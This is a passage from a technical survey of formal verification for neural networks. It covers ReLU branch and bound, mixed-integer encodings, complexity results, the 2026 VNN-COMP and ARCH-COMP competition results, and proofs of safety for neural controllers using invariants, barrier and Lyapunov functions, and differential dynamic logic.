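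If h₁ is off, y equals h₂, which cannot exceed 2, so the solver can close this case without deciding whether h₂ is on. If h₁ is on, the solver has to split on h₂ too. It therefore closes three cases instead of four. The reduction is small here, but in a large network the solver may never have to split on most of the ReLUs, and postponing splits is the method's main advantage.

*Marabou 2.0* (2024) describes Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, which began as a new implementation of Reluplex's procedure with its own linear-programming engine. Isac and colleagues use Marabou as the theory solver and CaDiCaL, a solver for purely logical problems, to choose the cases. This combination allows conflict-driven clause learning, which accounts for much of the success of logical solvers. When a series of choices leads to a contradiction, the solver traces which choices the contradiction depended on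 and records that they can't occur together.

Suppose a network has 50 unstable ReLUs, and after choosing on or off for 20 of them, the solver reaches a contradiction that depends only on units 3 and 7 both being off. It records the clause "unit 3 is on or unit 7 is on". This excludes a quarter of the 2⁵⁰ on-off patterns, including patterns in parts of the search the solver has not reached. Without the clause, the solver might reach the same contradiction again thousands of times.

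### One binary variable per unstable ReLU

Mixed-integer programming handles linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Engineers used it for scheduling and logistics long before anyone applied it to networks, so mature solvers already exist. The encoding gives each unstable ReLU, with lower limit l < 0 and upper limit u > 0 on its argument, a variable δ that must be 0 or 1:

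h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ uδ, h ≤ z − l(1 − δ)

If δ = 1, the last constraint becomes h ≤ z, which together with h ≥ z forces h = z. If δ = 0, the third constraint forces h = 0, and h ≥ z then requires z ≤ 0. The encoding is therefore exact. Stable ReLUs need no δ, because the bounds already show which case applies.

The mixed-integer solver first lets δ take any value between 0 and 1. For a given z, h can then be largest at δ = (z − l)/(u − l), where both of its upper limits equal u(z − l)/(u − l). This is the upper line of the triangle relaxation, so the solver starts from the same bound as the best single-neuron method. In the example, that bound is 3, reached at x = (1, 0) with δ₁ = δ₂ = 0.75, which corresponds to no real state of either unit. The solver picks one of these variables, sets it to 0 in one case and 1 in another, and continues in each case.

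The starting bounds l and u matter a great deal. If the encoding used loose bounds of −100 and 100 for both ReLUs, the relaxation would allow h = 50 at z = 0 and the first bound would be useless, though the final answer would still be right. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, therefore computes tight bounds by its own methods before passing a small network to a mixed-integer solver.

Solvers can also add cuts, which are inequalities that every valid solution satisfies but some fractional ones do not. In the example, the four cases confirm that h₁ + h₂ ≤ 1 + x₁ is a valid cut. At x = (1, 0), it limits the sum to 2, where the relaxation had allowed 3. Since x₁ is at most 1, this cut proves y ≤ 2 without a split. Cuts this strong are generally hard to find, and most cuts tighten the bound only slightly.

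### Branch and bound on a GPU

A mixed-integer solver runs a linear program for each case. α,β-CROWN usually replaces it with the much cheaper linear bound propagation, and accepts that looser bounds may mean more cases. The procedure is as follows:

1. Run an attack, a quick search for an input that violates the specification. If it finds one, return "violated".
2. Compute a fast bound for the whole input set. If the bound proves the specification, return "holds".
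3. Otherwise, split the problem in two and compute a bound for each part.
4. Discard the parts that the bounds prove, and keep splitting the rest until none remain, a counterexample turns up or time runs out.

The attack can use random starting points without weakening any guarantee, because it can only return "violated", along with an input that anyone can run through the network to check.

In the example, the whole set has a bound of 3. The part with h₁ off has a bound of 2, so the verifier discards it. The part with h₁ on still has a bound of 3. Splitting that part on h₂ gives two linear functions, both with a maximum of 2, which completes the proof.

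A verifier can split the inputs instead of the ReLUs. Halving the range of x₁, and then that of x₂ where x₁ is positive, gives three boxes with bounds of 4/3, 2.5 and 2.5, which is just enough to prove y ≤ 2.5. Splitting further never proves y ≤ 2, because the box at the corner (1, 1) always contains inputs on both sides of the line x₁ = x₂, where h₂ switches on. A box of width r at that corner has a bound of 2 + r/2, which is always above 2. Splitting the ReLUs proves y ≤ 2 in three cases. Input splitting therefore suits networks with few inputs and specifications with some margin, while ReLU splitting always terminates, at least in exact arithmetic.

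Every split brings new information, and the fast bounds need a way to use it. In the part with h₁ on and h₂ off, the network computes y = x₁ + x₂. Over the whole square this can be as low as −2, but the part contains only inputs with x₁ + x₂ ≥ 0. The verifier subtracts a multiple β of that constraint. For any β ≥ 0,

y ≥ (x₁ + x₂) − β(x₁ + x₂) = (1 − β)(x₁ + x₂)

and β = 1 gives y ≥ 0, which is exact. The verifier tunes β by gradient ascent, as it does the slopes of the lower lines. The α in the tool's name refers to those slopes and the β to these multipliers.

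The arithmetic in bound propagation is almost entirely matrix multiplication, which a graphics processor (GPU) can do for thousands of cases at once. Simplex, by contrast, is a long chain of small steps, each dependent on the one before. This difference probably explains much of why bound propagation overtook the older solvers on large networks.

### The price of splitting

A network with k unstable ReLUs has up to 2ᵏ cases to check. Ten unstable ReLUs give up to 1,024 cases, and fifty give up to about 10¹⁵, which would take 36 years to check at a million cases per second. Three hundred give up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰, too many for any computer to enumerate.

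Verifiers still settle queries about networks with far more ReLUs than that, because many ReLUs are stable over a small input set and need no split, and because discarding a part after d splits eliminates 2ᵏ⁻ᵈ patterns at once. The running time depends mainly on how many parts the bounds fail to rule out, and nobody can reliably predict that number from the size of the network.

The competition gives some evidence of how much splitting helps. One entrant, SuperSimple, runs an attack and then computes linear bounds with tuned slopes, but never splits. In the main track, Ladner and colleagues counted 544 proofs from SuperSimple and 1,982 from α,β-CROWN. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit of splitting, because SuperSimple ran without a GPU and several of the image benchmarks excluded queries that plain linear bounds could prove. On the CIFAR-100 benchmark of small photographs in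 100 classes, for instance, SuperSimple proved no queries and α,β-CROWN proved 127.

Another benchmark isolates the effect of unstable units. Its generator, ReluSplitter, rewrites a network to have more unstable ReLUs but the same outputs. This is easy in principle, because z = c + ReLU(z − c) − ReLU(c − z) for any constant c, and both new units are unstable if c lies inside the range of z. SuperSimple settled 52 of the 120 queries in this benchmark, while α,β-CROWN settled all of them. The difficulty of a query therefore depends partly on how the network is written, not only on the function it computes.

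### Complexity results

A cleverer algorithm probably can't avoid the exponential worst case, because deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete when the requirements on its inputs and outputs are linear. Many problems in scheduling and logic are also NP-complete. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to any of these problems, but no known method always finds one quickly. A method that did so for one NP-complete problem would lead to fast methods for all of them.

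The proof has two halves. Checking is quick because someone who guesses the right on-off pattern has only a linear program left to solve. To show that the problem is as hard as the others, it is enough to rewrite a known NP-complete problem as a verification query. The competition's SAT ReLU benchmark does this with 3-SAT, which asks whether some assignment of true and false satisfies a list of clauses such as "x₁ or not x₂ or x₃". Here is one way to build the network, with an input between 0 and 1 for each variable:

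- For each clause, one hidden unit outputs 1 if the clause fails. For the clause above it is ReLU(x₂ − x₁ − x₃), which equals 1 at x₁ = 0, x₂ = 1, x₃ = 0 and 0 at every other combination of zeros and ones.
- The first output is 1 minus the sum of these units, so at inputs of 0 and 1 it reaches 1 only if every clause is satisfied.
- For each variable, two more units compute ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1). This is 0 when x is 0 or 1 and positive in between. The second output adds these up.

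An input is then a satisfying assignment exactly when its first output is at least 1 and its second is at most 0. The network has only one hidden layer, so even shallow networks are hard to verify in the worst case. NP-complete problems often have easy instances, though, and four tools settled all 100 such queries in the benchmark, which have up to 100 variables.

NP-completeness also means that a "violated" verdict always has short evidence, namely the violating input, while a "holds" verdict may have none. Unless the complexity classes NP and coNP are equal, which most theorists doubt, some true specifications have no short proof in any proof system, so a complete verifier will sometimes have to produce an enormous proof or search through an enormous number of cases.

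These results concern idealised networks that compute with real numbers. Many deployed networks are quantised: they store weights and intermediate results as small integers to save memory and power, and the rounding can change their outputs. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić proved that verifying the exact behaviour of a quantised network is PSPACE-hard when the specification refers to individual bits. PSPACE contains every problem that a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the input size, however long it takes, and most theorists believe that it contains problems much harder than those in NP. If they are right, no compact mixed-integer encoding can capture every query of this kind. An engineer can verify the idealised network instead, but the proof may not hold for the deployed network on inputs where rounding matters.

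Verification is even harder for some transformers, the architecture behind language models. Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange studied a class of transformers common in theoretical work, with inputs of any length and unlimited numerical precision. They proved that whether any input leads to a given output is undecidable for this class, meaning that no program can answer every such query correctly, even with unlimited time. With fixed-width arithmetic the question becomes decidable, but it remains extremely hard in the worst case. Real transformers run on finite hardware with a maximum input length, so undecidability does not strictly apply to them, but there are far too many inputs of realistic length to try them all.

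### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP has run every year since 2020. Its organisers run all the tools on rented machines of equal cost. Each query consists of a network, a specification and a time limit. A correct "holds" or "violated" earns 10 points, a wrong answer loses 150, and "unknown" or a timeout earns nothing. A tool that guesses therefore needs to be right more than 15 times out of 16 to gain points. Each benchmark, a set of related queries, counts equally towards the final score. The best tool on a benchmark gets 100 points, and the others get points in proportion to their results.

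The 2026 round had 24 benchmarks in the regular track and 6 in an extended track for benchmarks with fewer votes from the participants. The 2025 round had 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. The organisers presented the 2026 results in Lisbon on 24 July. The table gives results for the regular track, and its counts of proofs and counterexamples are from 2026, out of 3,373 queries.

| Tool | Score 2026 (maximum 2,400) | Proofs | Counterexamples | Score 2025 (maximum 1,600) |
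|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1566.9 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | did not enter |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 1228.4 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 1430.2 |

After the 2025 round, Kaulen and colleagues wrote that the best tools seemed to be converging on branch and bound with linear bound propagation on GPUs, and Ladner and colleagues concluded the same a year later. Even NeuralSAT, which organises its search like an SMT solver and learns clauses, uses over-approximations of the network to rule out cases. It lost all its points on two benchmarks to penalties, which partly explains its drop from second place to fourth.

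The surprise in the table is Vibecheck, which developers at Stony Brook University built in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming tool. It combines most of the methods described so far, including zonotopes, star sets, mixed-integer programming and its own GPU branch and bound, and it received no penalties in the regular track. Apparently the known techniques are now documented well enough that an AI system can help assemble them into a competitive verifier quickly.

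Developers may tune their tools to each benchmark, so a newcomer who downloads the winning tool may not get the same results. The α,β-CROWN team also proposed seven of the 24 regular benchmarks. This does not seem to have helped it much, because it came first or tied for first on all but three of the 24, and those three were among its own seven. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV*, whose data included the 2022 competition, found that the top verifiers complemented each other more than any one dominated, with nnenum and PeregriNN each solving many queries that the other missed. In 2026 the winner's lead was more consistent, but someone with a single important query would still do well to try several tools.

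A tool can earn points for a "holds" verdict without proving it, because the organisers accept the verdict unless another tool produces a valid counterexample. One entrant, SobolBox, bases some of its "holds" verdicts on sampled points and numerical optimisation. Its developer openly describes these verdicts as unsound, but they earned the same 10 points as other tools' proofs.

### What verifiers can now settle

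ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that issue turn advisories to prevent aircraft collisions, was the field's standard test for years. Each network has five inputs, five outputs and 300 ReLUs in six layers. *Reluplex* used a prototype of the system to show that it could handle networks ten times larger than earlier methods could. Some of the original queries took days, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools settled all 186 specifications, of which 139 hold and 47 are false, within a limit of 116 seconds each. α,β-CROWN often needed about two seconds. The benchmark is now mainly useful as a historical measure of progress.

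Harder benchmarks give a better picture of the current limits. The table shows what α,β-CROWN achieved on some of them.

| Benchmark | Parameters in the network | Proved | Violated | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Stability of a quadrotor controller | 275 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Tiny ImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
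| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic signs, binarised networks | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

The number of parameters in a network is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. α,β-CROWN proved every query about VGG-16, the largest network in the competition, but some of the 18 specifications allow only a single pixel to change, so most of the network's units can hardly vary. The quadrotor benchmark has a tiny network, but its specification is closer to a real safety requirement. A score that falls as the simulated aircraft flies must behave correctly throughout rings of possible states. Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of these queries, and both settled all 80.

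The vision transformers are much smaller than any transformer in practical use. To make verification feasible, the benchmark's proposers reduced the number of layers and replaced one standard component. Another tool, ACT, returned "holds" for all 200 queries. If ACT is right, none remain unsettled. No one refuted its results, but the proposers had removed queries with easily found counterexamples, and they warn that the benchmark may therefore fail to expose an unsound verifier. It is safer to treat the 77 queries in the table as open until someone checks ACT's proofs.

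Binarised networks replace most weights or activations with −1 or +1, and their outputs can jump when an input changes. No tool proved any of the 45 traffic-sign queries, although α,β-CROWN found counterexamples for 36 of them.

Even the best verifiers can run out of time on networks trained to be easy to verify. For a new benchmark, Kaulen trained six such classifiers and gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 robustness queries. About 5% timed out. On CIFAR-10, with a permitted change of 2/255 per pixel, making the network wider raised its ordinary accuracy from 83.54% to 85.37% but lowered its certified accuracy from 66.04% to 60.28%. Timeouts also rose, from 6.58% to 14.33%. If the property held in every query that timed out, certified accuracy would be 74.61% for the wider network and 72.62% for the narrower one, so the verifier left too many queries undecided for these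 figures to show which network is more robust.

Language models are further out of reach. Two tools settled all 1,080 queries in the competition's safeNLP benchmark, which concerns sentences, including medical questions and questions about whether the user is talking to a machine. But the verified networks have only about 4,000 parameters. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, and the proof covers a box of such lists but not the language model itself. A new paraphrase of a sentence may fall outside the box.

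## Model checking and proofs for systems that run over time

Bound propagation and branch-and-bound check properties of a single pass through a network. A cruise controller that updates ten times a second makes 36,000 passes in an hour, and each output affects the input to the next pass. Every command can stay within its limits while the car slowly closes in on the one ahead. A proof about the car therefore needs a model of the physical system the network controls, which control engineers call the plant, and a way to reason about many steps in a row.

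### Transition systems and temporal requirements

A transition system consists of a set of states, a set of starting states, and a rule that gives the possible next states for each state. A state contains every number needed to predict what happens next, such as the positions and speeds of two cars. The rule may allow several next states, which lets a model include wind, sensor noise or another driver's choices.

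Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, write the rule for a neural controller as

next(x) = { x + (F(x) + B·u(x) + ε)·δ : ε ∈ E }

Here F(x) is the plant's own motion, u(x) is the network's output, B translates that output into an effect on the plant, ε is a disturbance from a permitted set E, and δ is the length of a time step.

A temporal requirement constrains whole runs of the system. Akinwande and colleagues use avoid requirements, under which no run may enter an unsafe set at any step up to a horizon T, and reach requirements, under which every run must enter a goal set by step T. Without a horizon, these become "always safe" and "eventually at the goal". A finite run can refute the first by entering an unsafe state, but not the second, because the run might still reach the goal later.

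Model checking automatically explores a transition system to check whether a requirement holds. If the system has few enough states, a program can follow the transitions until it finds no new states, and its answer then covers unlimited time. Positions and speeds take far too many values for this, so a model checker for a closed loop has to use formulas or sets that each describe many states.

A system whose state is a single number is enough to compare the methods. Let x be a car's distance from the centre of its lane, and let it change by the rule x' = 0.8x + 0.3u, where x' is the next value of x and u is the network's output. Suppose the car starts with |x| ≤ 1 and a verifier has proved that |u| ≤ 1 for all relevant inputs.

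### Checking the first k steps

Bounded model checking asks a solver for a run that goes wrong within k steps. The query is a single formula:

Start(s₀) ∧ Step(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ Step(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ (Bad(s₀) ∨ … ∨ Bad(sₖ))

Start describes the starting states, Step is the transition rule, and Bad describes the states that violate the requirement. The symbol ∨ means "or". A solution lists the states of a run that begins in a starting state, makes k legal transitions and is in a bad state at some point. An engineer can replay this run in a simulator.

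If the formula has no solution, no run of the model violates the requirement at any step from 0 to k. The proof covers every starting state and every permitted disturbance, but it does not cover any step after k.

That extra step can matter. Suppose the network in the lane example always outputs 1, and the requirement is |x| ≤ 1.495. Starting from x = 1, the state after k steps is 1.5 − 0.5 × 0.8ᵏ, which is 1.4942 at step 20 and 1.4954 at step 21. A bounded check with k = 20 correctly finds no violation, but the car breaks the limit one step later. A larger k would reveal the problem. But if a requirement holds forever, as |x| ≤ 1.5 does here, this method alone cannot prove it for any value of k.

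Increasing k also adds a lot of computation, because every Step contains its own copy of the network. A controller with 300 ReLUs becomes a query with 6,000 ReLUs after 20 steps. The same applies to networks with a memory. In one study from Newcomb and Ochoa's review, Moradkhani and colleagues (2023) encode the step-to-step equations of an LSTM, a common recurrent network, and give them to an SMT solver that supports bounded model checking.

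A standard cruise-control benchmark has a horizon of only five seconds. Two cars are driving safely when the one in front starts to brake, and the network controlling the rear car must keep the gap above 10 metres plus the distance the rear car travels in 1.4 seconds. *Polyhedral Enclosures* (2025) formalises this as 50 steps of 0.1 seconds with an unsafe set that is empty after step 50, so a collision at step 51 would not count as a violation. Under the benchmark's equations, the front car slows from about 32 metres per second and is still travelling at over 20 when the check ends.

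### Following sets of states

Reachability tools apply the idea behind bound propagation over successive time steps. They start from a set X₀ that contains all the starting states and compute sets X₁, X₂ and so on, each containing every state the system can be in at that step. If none of these sets overlaps the unsafe states, the avoid requirement holds up to the horizon. If one of these sets lies entirely inside the goal set, the reach requirement holds. If a set overlaps the unsafe states, the result is only "unknown", as it is for a single pass.

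In the lane example, the sets are intervals. The bound on |x| starts at 1, grows to 1.1 after one step, 1.18 after two and 1.244 after three, and approaches 1.5. This growth is real if the network can output anything between −1 and 1. Much of the growth that practical tools compute is not real, for several reasons.

The first is lost dependence between the state and the network's output. If the plant is instead x' = 1.1x + 0.3u and the network computes u = −x, then x' = 0.8x, and the true range shrinks by a fifth at each step. A tool that keeps separate ranges for x and u makes the same error as interval bounds inside a network. Starting from |x| ≤ 1, it gets |x'| ≤ 1.1 + 0.3 = 1.4. After ten steps its range is about ±29, while the true range is about ±0.11.

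Simple shapes cause a second kind of growth, called wrapping error. If a system rotates a square by 45 degrees, the smallest upright box around the result is √2 times as wide. After eight steps the square is back where it started, but the computed box is 16 times as wide. Nonlinear dynamics add further error, because a tool has to enclose sines, products and squares in shapes it can compute with. Most plants also move continuously between two outputs of the network, so many tools enclose this motion with Taylor models, which combine a polynomial with an interval for the error. These errors accumulate from step to step, as they do from layer to layer within the network.

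CLIPPER, a tool by Akinwande and colleagues, reduces the growth in two ways. It can carry linear bounds through several time steps instead of drawing a new box at each one, which preserves some of the dependence between x and u. It also applies branch and bound to the closed loop, splitting the states at intermediate steps as well as at the start. On two test problems, adding the intermediate splits gave final sets 1.4 and 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting set, with the same number of pieces.

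Akinwande and colleagues tested CLIPPER on 12 problems. Eight had true specifications, and CLIPPER proved six of them. On a car-like robot it took 79 seconds, while an older tool that encodes everything as a mixed-integer program took over four and a half hours. CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich that uses more flexible shapes than CLIPPER's boxes, took only 13 seconds. The robot turns as it drives, and Akinwande's team suspects that wrapping error in the boxes explains why CLIPPER was slower than CORA.

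### The 2026 competition on neural controllers

ARCH-COMP is an annual "friendly competition" whose organisers compare tools without ranking them. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the competition's eighth round for neural controllers, in which the tools CORA, CROWN-Reach, immrax and JuliaReach attempted 12 benchmarks. CROWN-Reach combines α,β-CROWN's bounds on the network with Taylor models of the plant.

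| Benchmark | Time covered | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 5 s | All four tools proved it, in 0.1 to 3.2 s |
| Cart with a rotating weight, three networks | 5 or 20 s | At least three tools proved each case |
| Car-like robot | 10 s | Three tools proved it |
| Single pendulum | 1 s | Three tools proved it; immrax found a violation in a different model |
| Attitude of a rigid body | 3 s | Three tools proved it |
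| Quadrotor | 5 s | CORA proved it in 33 s and CROWN-Reach in 58 minutes |
| Robot navigation, two networks | 6 s | CORA and CROWN-Reach proved both cases |
| Double pendulum, two networks | 0.4 or 1 s | Two tools proved one case; three refuted the other |
| Vertical collision avoidance | 10 s | Proofs for some climb rates, violations for others |
| Airplane | 2 s | Three tools found a violation |
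| Pole balanced on a cart | 10 s | CORA proved it for a smaller starting set |
| Spacecraft docking | 40 s | No tool settled it |

Seven of the 12 benchmarks have a proof for every case. The longest proof covers 20 seconds, and no network in the competition has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers. These networks are far smaller than the image classifiers that verifiers can handle in a single pass. The plant equations and the repeated feedback account for much of the difference.

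The cart-and-pole result covers only about 2.6% of the original volume of starting states, because CORA shrank the starting range of each of the four state variables to 40% of its original width. The controller acts every 0.02 seconds, so a 10-second run has 500 rounds of feedback. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that this high frequency makes the computed sets grow.

They blame the docking failure on its safety rule, a nonlinear speed limit that depends on the distance to the other spacecraft. The growth of the computed sets may also be a large part of the problem. CORA's set "explodes over time" while simulated runs look stable, and a set that large would probably fail a simpler rule too. JuliaReach proved the requirement after halving the range of starting speeds, which also suggests that set growth contributes to the failure.

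The collision-avoidance proofs don't cover every pilot response the benchmark allows. The pilot may respond to each instruction with any of several accelerations, and the requirement is supposed to hold for all of them. The tools considered only a fixed choice, either the middle acceleration or the one that brings the aircraft closest together at each step. The second choice is pessimistic for the next step but may not be the worst over ten steps. The violations are more conclusive, because a single permitted sequence of accelerations that leads to a near-collision refutes the requirement.

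The training method again had a large effect. CORA needed 412 seconds to prove the navigation requirement for a network with ordinary training, and 2.3 seconds for one trained on whole sets of states. The double pendulum's controller labels can be misleading, however. The "more robust" controller violates its specification, while the "less robust" one satisfies a specification with wider limits.

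The tools settled nearly the same cases as in 2025. The main improvement was speed, with JuliaReach's longest proof falling from 40 minutes to 14. In *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic*, Teuber, Mitsch and Platzer (2024) objected to guarantees that last seconds instead of minutes or hours, arguing that a cruise controller's safety must not depend on the length of the trip. That objection still applies to every proof in the table.

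### Invariants and unlimited time

To cover unlimited time, a verifier can look for a set of states that the system never leaves. An inductive invariant is a set S that satisfies three conditions:

1. Every starting state is in S.
2. From any state in S, every possible next state is also in S.
3. S contains no unsafe state.

The first two conditions imply that the state is in S at step 0, and therefore at step 1 and every later step. The third condition then implies that the state is never unsafe. The verifier has to check only one step, but from every state in S.

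In the lane example, take S to be the interval |x| ≤ 1.5. If x is in S and |u| ≤ 1, then

|x'| ≤ 0.8 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 1.5

so x' is in S as well. The car starts with |x| ≤ 1, which is inside S, so |x| ≤ 1.5 holds forever. One line of arithmetic has replaced an endless series of bounded checks. A 20-step bounded check of the same requirement would involve 20 copies of the network and would cover 20 steps.

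This proof divides into a claim about the network, that |u| ≤ 1 whenever |x| ≤ 1.5, and a claim about the plant. Zhou and Tripakis (2024), whose study is also in Newcomb and Ochoa's review, divide proofs for real controllers the same way. They give the claim about the network to a neural-network verifier and the claim about the plant to an SMT solver.

The example is easy because the plant tends to return to the centre by itself. If 0.8 were replaced by 1.1, the bound |u| ≤ 1 would not be enough, since an interval of half-width r could grow to 1.1r + 0.3, which is always larger than r. The proof would need to use the fact that the network steers back towards the centre, so connecting the two claims would take more information than a single range for u.

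Choosing S is the hard part. The interval |x| ≤ 1.2 contains all the starting states but is not an invariant, because the bound after one step is 0.96 + 0.3 = 1.26, which is greater than 1.2. Failing this check does not show that the system is unsafe, because it may leave S from a state that no real run reaches, and a different S might work.

### Barrier and Lyapunov functions

A barrier function describes an invariant with a score B(x). In the simplest form, for a system that moves in steps, B(x) ≤ 0 at every starting state, B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state, and a state with B(x) ≤ 0 can only lead to another such state. The set where B(x) ≤ 0 is then an inductive invariant. For the lane example, B(x) = |x| − 1.5 works. When a plant moves continuously, the last condition usually becomes a limit on how fast B may rise along the plant's motion, which a verifier can check without solving the plant's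 equations. The same kind of function can also filter a controller's actions during operation, but this section uses it for proofs made beforehand.

*Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity* (2026) uses a more general version, the K-inductive barrier certificate, which is checked over K steps instead of one. Suppose a system rotates the state by 45 degrees at each step and shrinks it by a fifth. It starts in the square where both coordinates lie between −1 and 1, and it is unsafe if either coordinate reaches 1.2 in absolute value. One step takes the corner (1, 1) to a point on an axis 1.13 from the centre, which is outside the square but still safe. After two steps, every state that started in the square is back inside it. The square therefore fails the one-step test, but checking two steps is enough to prove that the system always stays safe.

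The paper also gives a theorem that a system is safe against all permitted disturbances if and only if a certificate of this kind exists. But the theorem doesn't limit how complicated the certificate may be or provide a way to find it.

A Lyapunov function V supports a different claim, that the system settles at a target state. V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else in some region, and it decreases along every run until the run reaches the target. If the network in the lane example outputs u = −x whenever |x| ≤ 1, then x' = 0.5x, and V(x) = x² falls to a quarter of its value at each step. If we know only that |u| ≤ 1, no such proof is possible, because the network might output 1 at x = 0 and push the car to x = 0.3.

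A Lyapunov function V also gives invariants. If V decreases throughout the set where V(x) ≤ c, no run that starts in that set can leave it. Engineers use such a set as a proved part of the region of attraction, the set of starting states from which the system settles at the target.

### Learned certificates

Engineers used to find these functions by hand or search for polynomials of a fixed form. Zhao and colleagues (2023), also covered in Newcomb and Ochoa's review, still search for polynomials. They enclose a network's behaviour in a polynomial model and then look for a polynomial barrier function. Many researchers now train a second network as the certificate, often together with the controller. *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which training enforces the conditions at sampled states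 and a verifier then checks them over a continuous region.

The two stages can form a loop, called counterexample-guided synthesis:

1. Train the certificate to satisfy its conditions at a collection of sampled states.
2. Search the whole region for a state where a condition fails.
3. If the search finds such a state, add it to the collection and train again.
4. If a sound verifier proves that no such state exists, stop.

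*Neural-NPV Control* (2026) follows this pattern: it trains a controller and a Lyapunov function together and adds the violating states to a buffer for the next round. Without a sound verifier in the last step, the certificate remains unproved, like the barrier functions that Tan and colleagues scored on sampled states. The loop may also run forever, since repairing one violation can cause another.

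States close to the target are particularly hard to verify because both V and its rate of decrease approach zero there, and a solver with a numerical tolerance cannot tell a small decrease from none. *Region of Attraction Estimate Learning and Verification for Nonlinear Systems* (2025) points out that some earlier certificates therefore fail to prove that the system settles at the target itself.

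One remedy is to verify the innermost region separately. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) does this for a neural controller that holds an iron ball at a set height. The solver dReal confirms the Lyapunov conditions over a region, and the behaviour close to the target follows from a linear approximation of the system. The approximation's eigenvalues determine whether small deviations grow or die out. They all have real parts of −7.48 or less, so the deviations die out quickly.

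Verifiers for single passes are useful here because the conditions concern one step or one rate of change. The quadrotor benchmark in VNN-COMP is of this type. In Kaulen and colleagues' summary of the 2025 round, α,β-CROWN's developers reported that a new method for discarding parts of the search could more than halve the running time on neural Lyapunov functions.

*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026) removes the separate verification stage by computing the training loss over whole sets of states with sound over-approximations. Only a loss of exactly zero proves that every barrier condition holds. Certified training of image classifiers, by contrast, only makes a later proof easier. Because the final loss value serves as the proof here, the code that computes it must meet the same standard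 as a verifier.

### Proofs in differential dynamic logic

Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for systems that combine computer decisions with continuous motion. The formula [α]φ means that φ holds after every possible run of the program α, which may contain differential equations, arbitrary choices and loops of any length. People write proofs in this logic with KeYmaera X, a tool that checks each step and automates part of the work.

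Prebet, Teuber and Platzer (2025), in *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X*, explain the method with a deliberately simple car. The car must stay at a positive position p, and its controller picks a velocity v at least once every T seconds. The proof goes as follows:

1. Define a control envelope, the set of all actions that the controller may take. Here it allows any v with p + Tv > 0.
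2. Prove that the envelope is safe. After t seconds, where t is at most T, the car is at p + tv. This lies between p and p + Tv, which are both positive, so p > 0 is an invariant.
3. Prove that the network stays inside the envelope. For every p > 0, its output v must satisfy p + Tv > 0.

The third step concerns only a single pass, so a neural-network verifier can check it. If the check succeeds, the infinite-time guarantee for the envelope also applies to the car with the network. The second step does not depend on the network, so developers who retrain the controller need to repeat only the third step.

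Teuber and colleagues introduced this combination and called it VerSAILLE. Realistic envelopes contain stopping distances, which depend on the square of the speed, but standard network verifiers accept only linear conditions. The team therefore built a second method, Mosaic, that breaks a polynomial query into linear ones without losing soundness or completeness. With it they proved infinite-time safety in some scenarios for a network that gives aircraft vertical collision-avoidance advice. In other scenarios the network was unsafe, and the tool listed all the regions where it could fail.

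*Vancomycert* (2026) also proves an invariant for a closed loop with a network that sets drug doses. It builds the invariant from the equations for how the drug moves through the body and acts on it, whereas VerSAILLE starts from an existing safety proof in differential dynamic logic.

Prebet and colleagues applied the logic to one car following another in a single motorway lane. Their envelope allows for a reaction time and braking power that vary within limits, and for a front car that can brake or accelerate at any moment. They proved that the cars never collide, however long the trip. KeYmaera X took about 15 seconds to check the main proof for the case where the controlled car is behind.

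Neither of the two networks they trained stayed within the envelope. For the first, the verifier found 14,917 regions of unsafe inputs. In simulations where the front car made an emergency stop, the car this network controlled crashed in 996 of 1,000 runs. The network's training had rarely included hard braking by the car in front.

The second network is a better test of the method because it looked safe. It was trained with frequent emergency stops and had no crashes in 1,000 simulated runs with a braking front car. The verifier still found 11,059 unsafe regions, and simulations that started from those regions produced 8,713 crashes. This count does not measure how often the network would crash in ordinary traffic, because the verifier chose the starting points. But a network with no crashes in 1,000 runs could still crash from thousands of starting points. The infinite-time theorem still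 holds for the envelope, but it does not apply to either network.

### What each method needs

| Method | Plant model | Horizon | Certificate | What a successful proof covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounded model checking | Transition rule as a formula | k steps | None | The first k steps |
| Reachable sets | Equations of motion and limits on disturbances | T seconds or steps | None | The time up to T |
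| Inductive invariant or barrier function | One step, or the direction of motion | None | A set or a function | Safety for unlimited time |
| Lyapunov function | One step, or the direction of motion | None | A function that decreases | Settling at the target |
| Differential dynamic logic | Equations with symbolic limits | None | An envelope and an invariant | Safety for unlimited time with any network that passes the check |

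The first two methods need no insight into why the system is safe, so they are easier to try on a new controller. The computation they require grows with the horizon. A certificate proves safety for all time, but someone has to find it by reasoning, search or training. A proof over a fixed horizon may be enough for a manoeuvre with a natural end, such as a landing, but not for a cruise controller, which has no set end time.

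Supermartingales, which resemble barrier and Lyapunov functions, extend the certificate approach to systems with random events and yield proven limits on a probability.

### What the plant model omits

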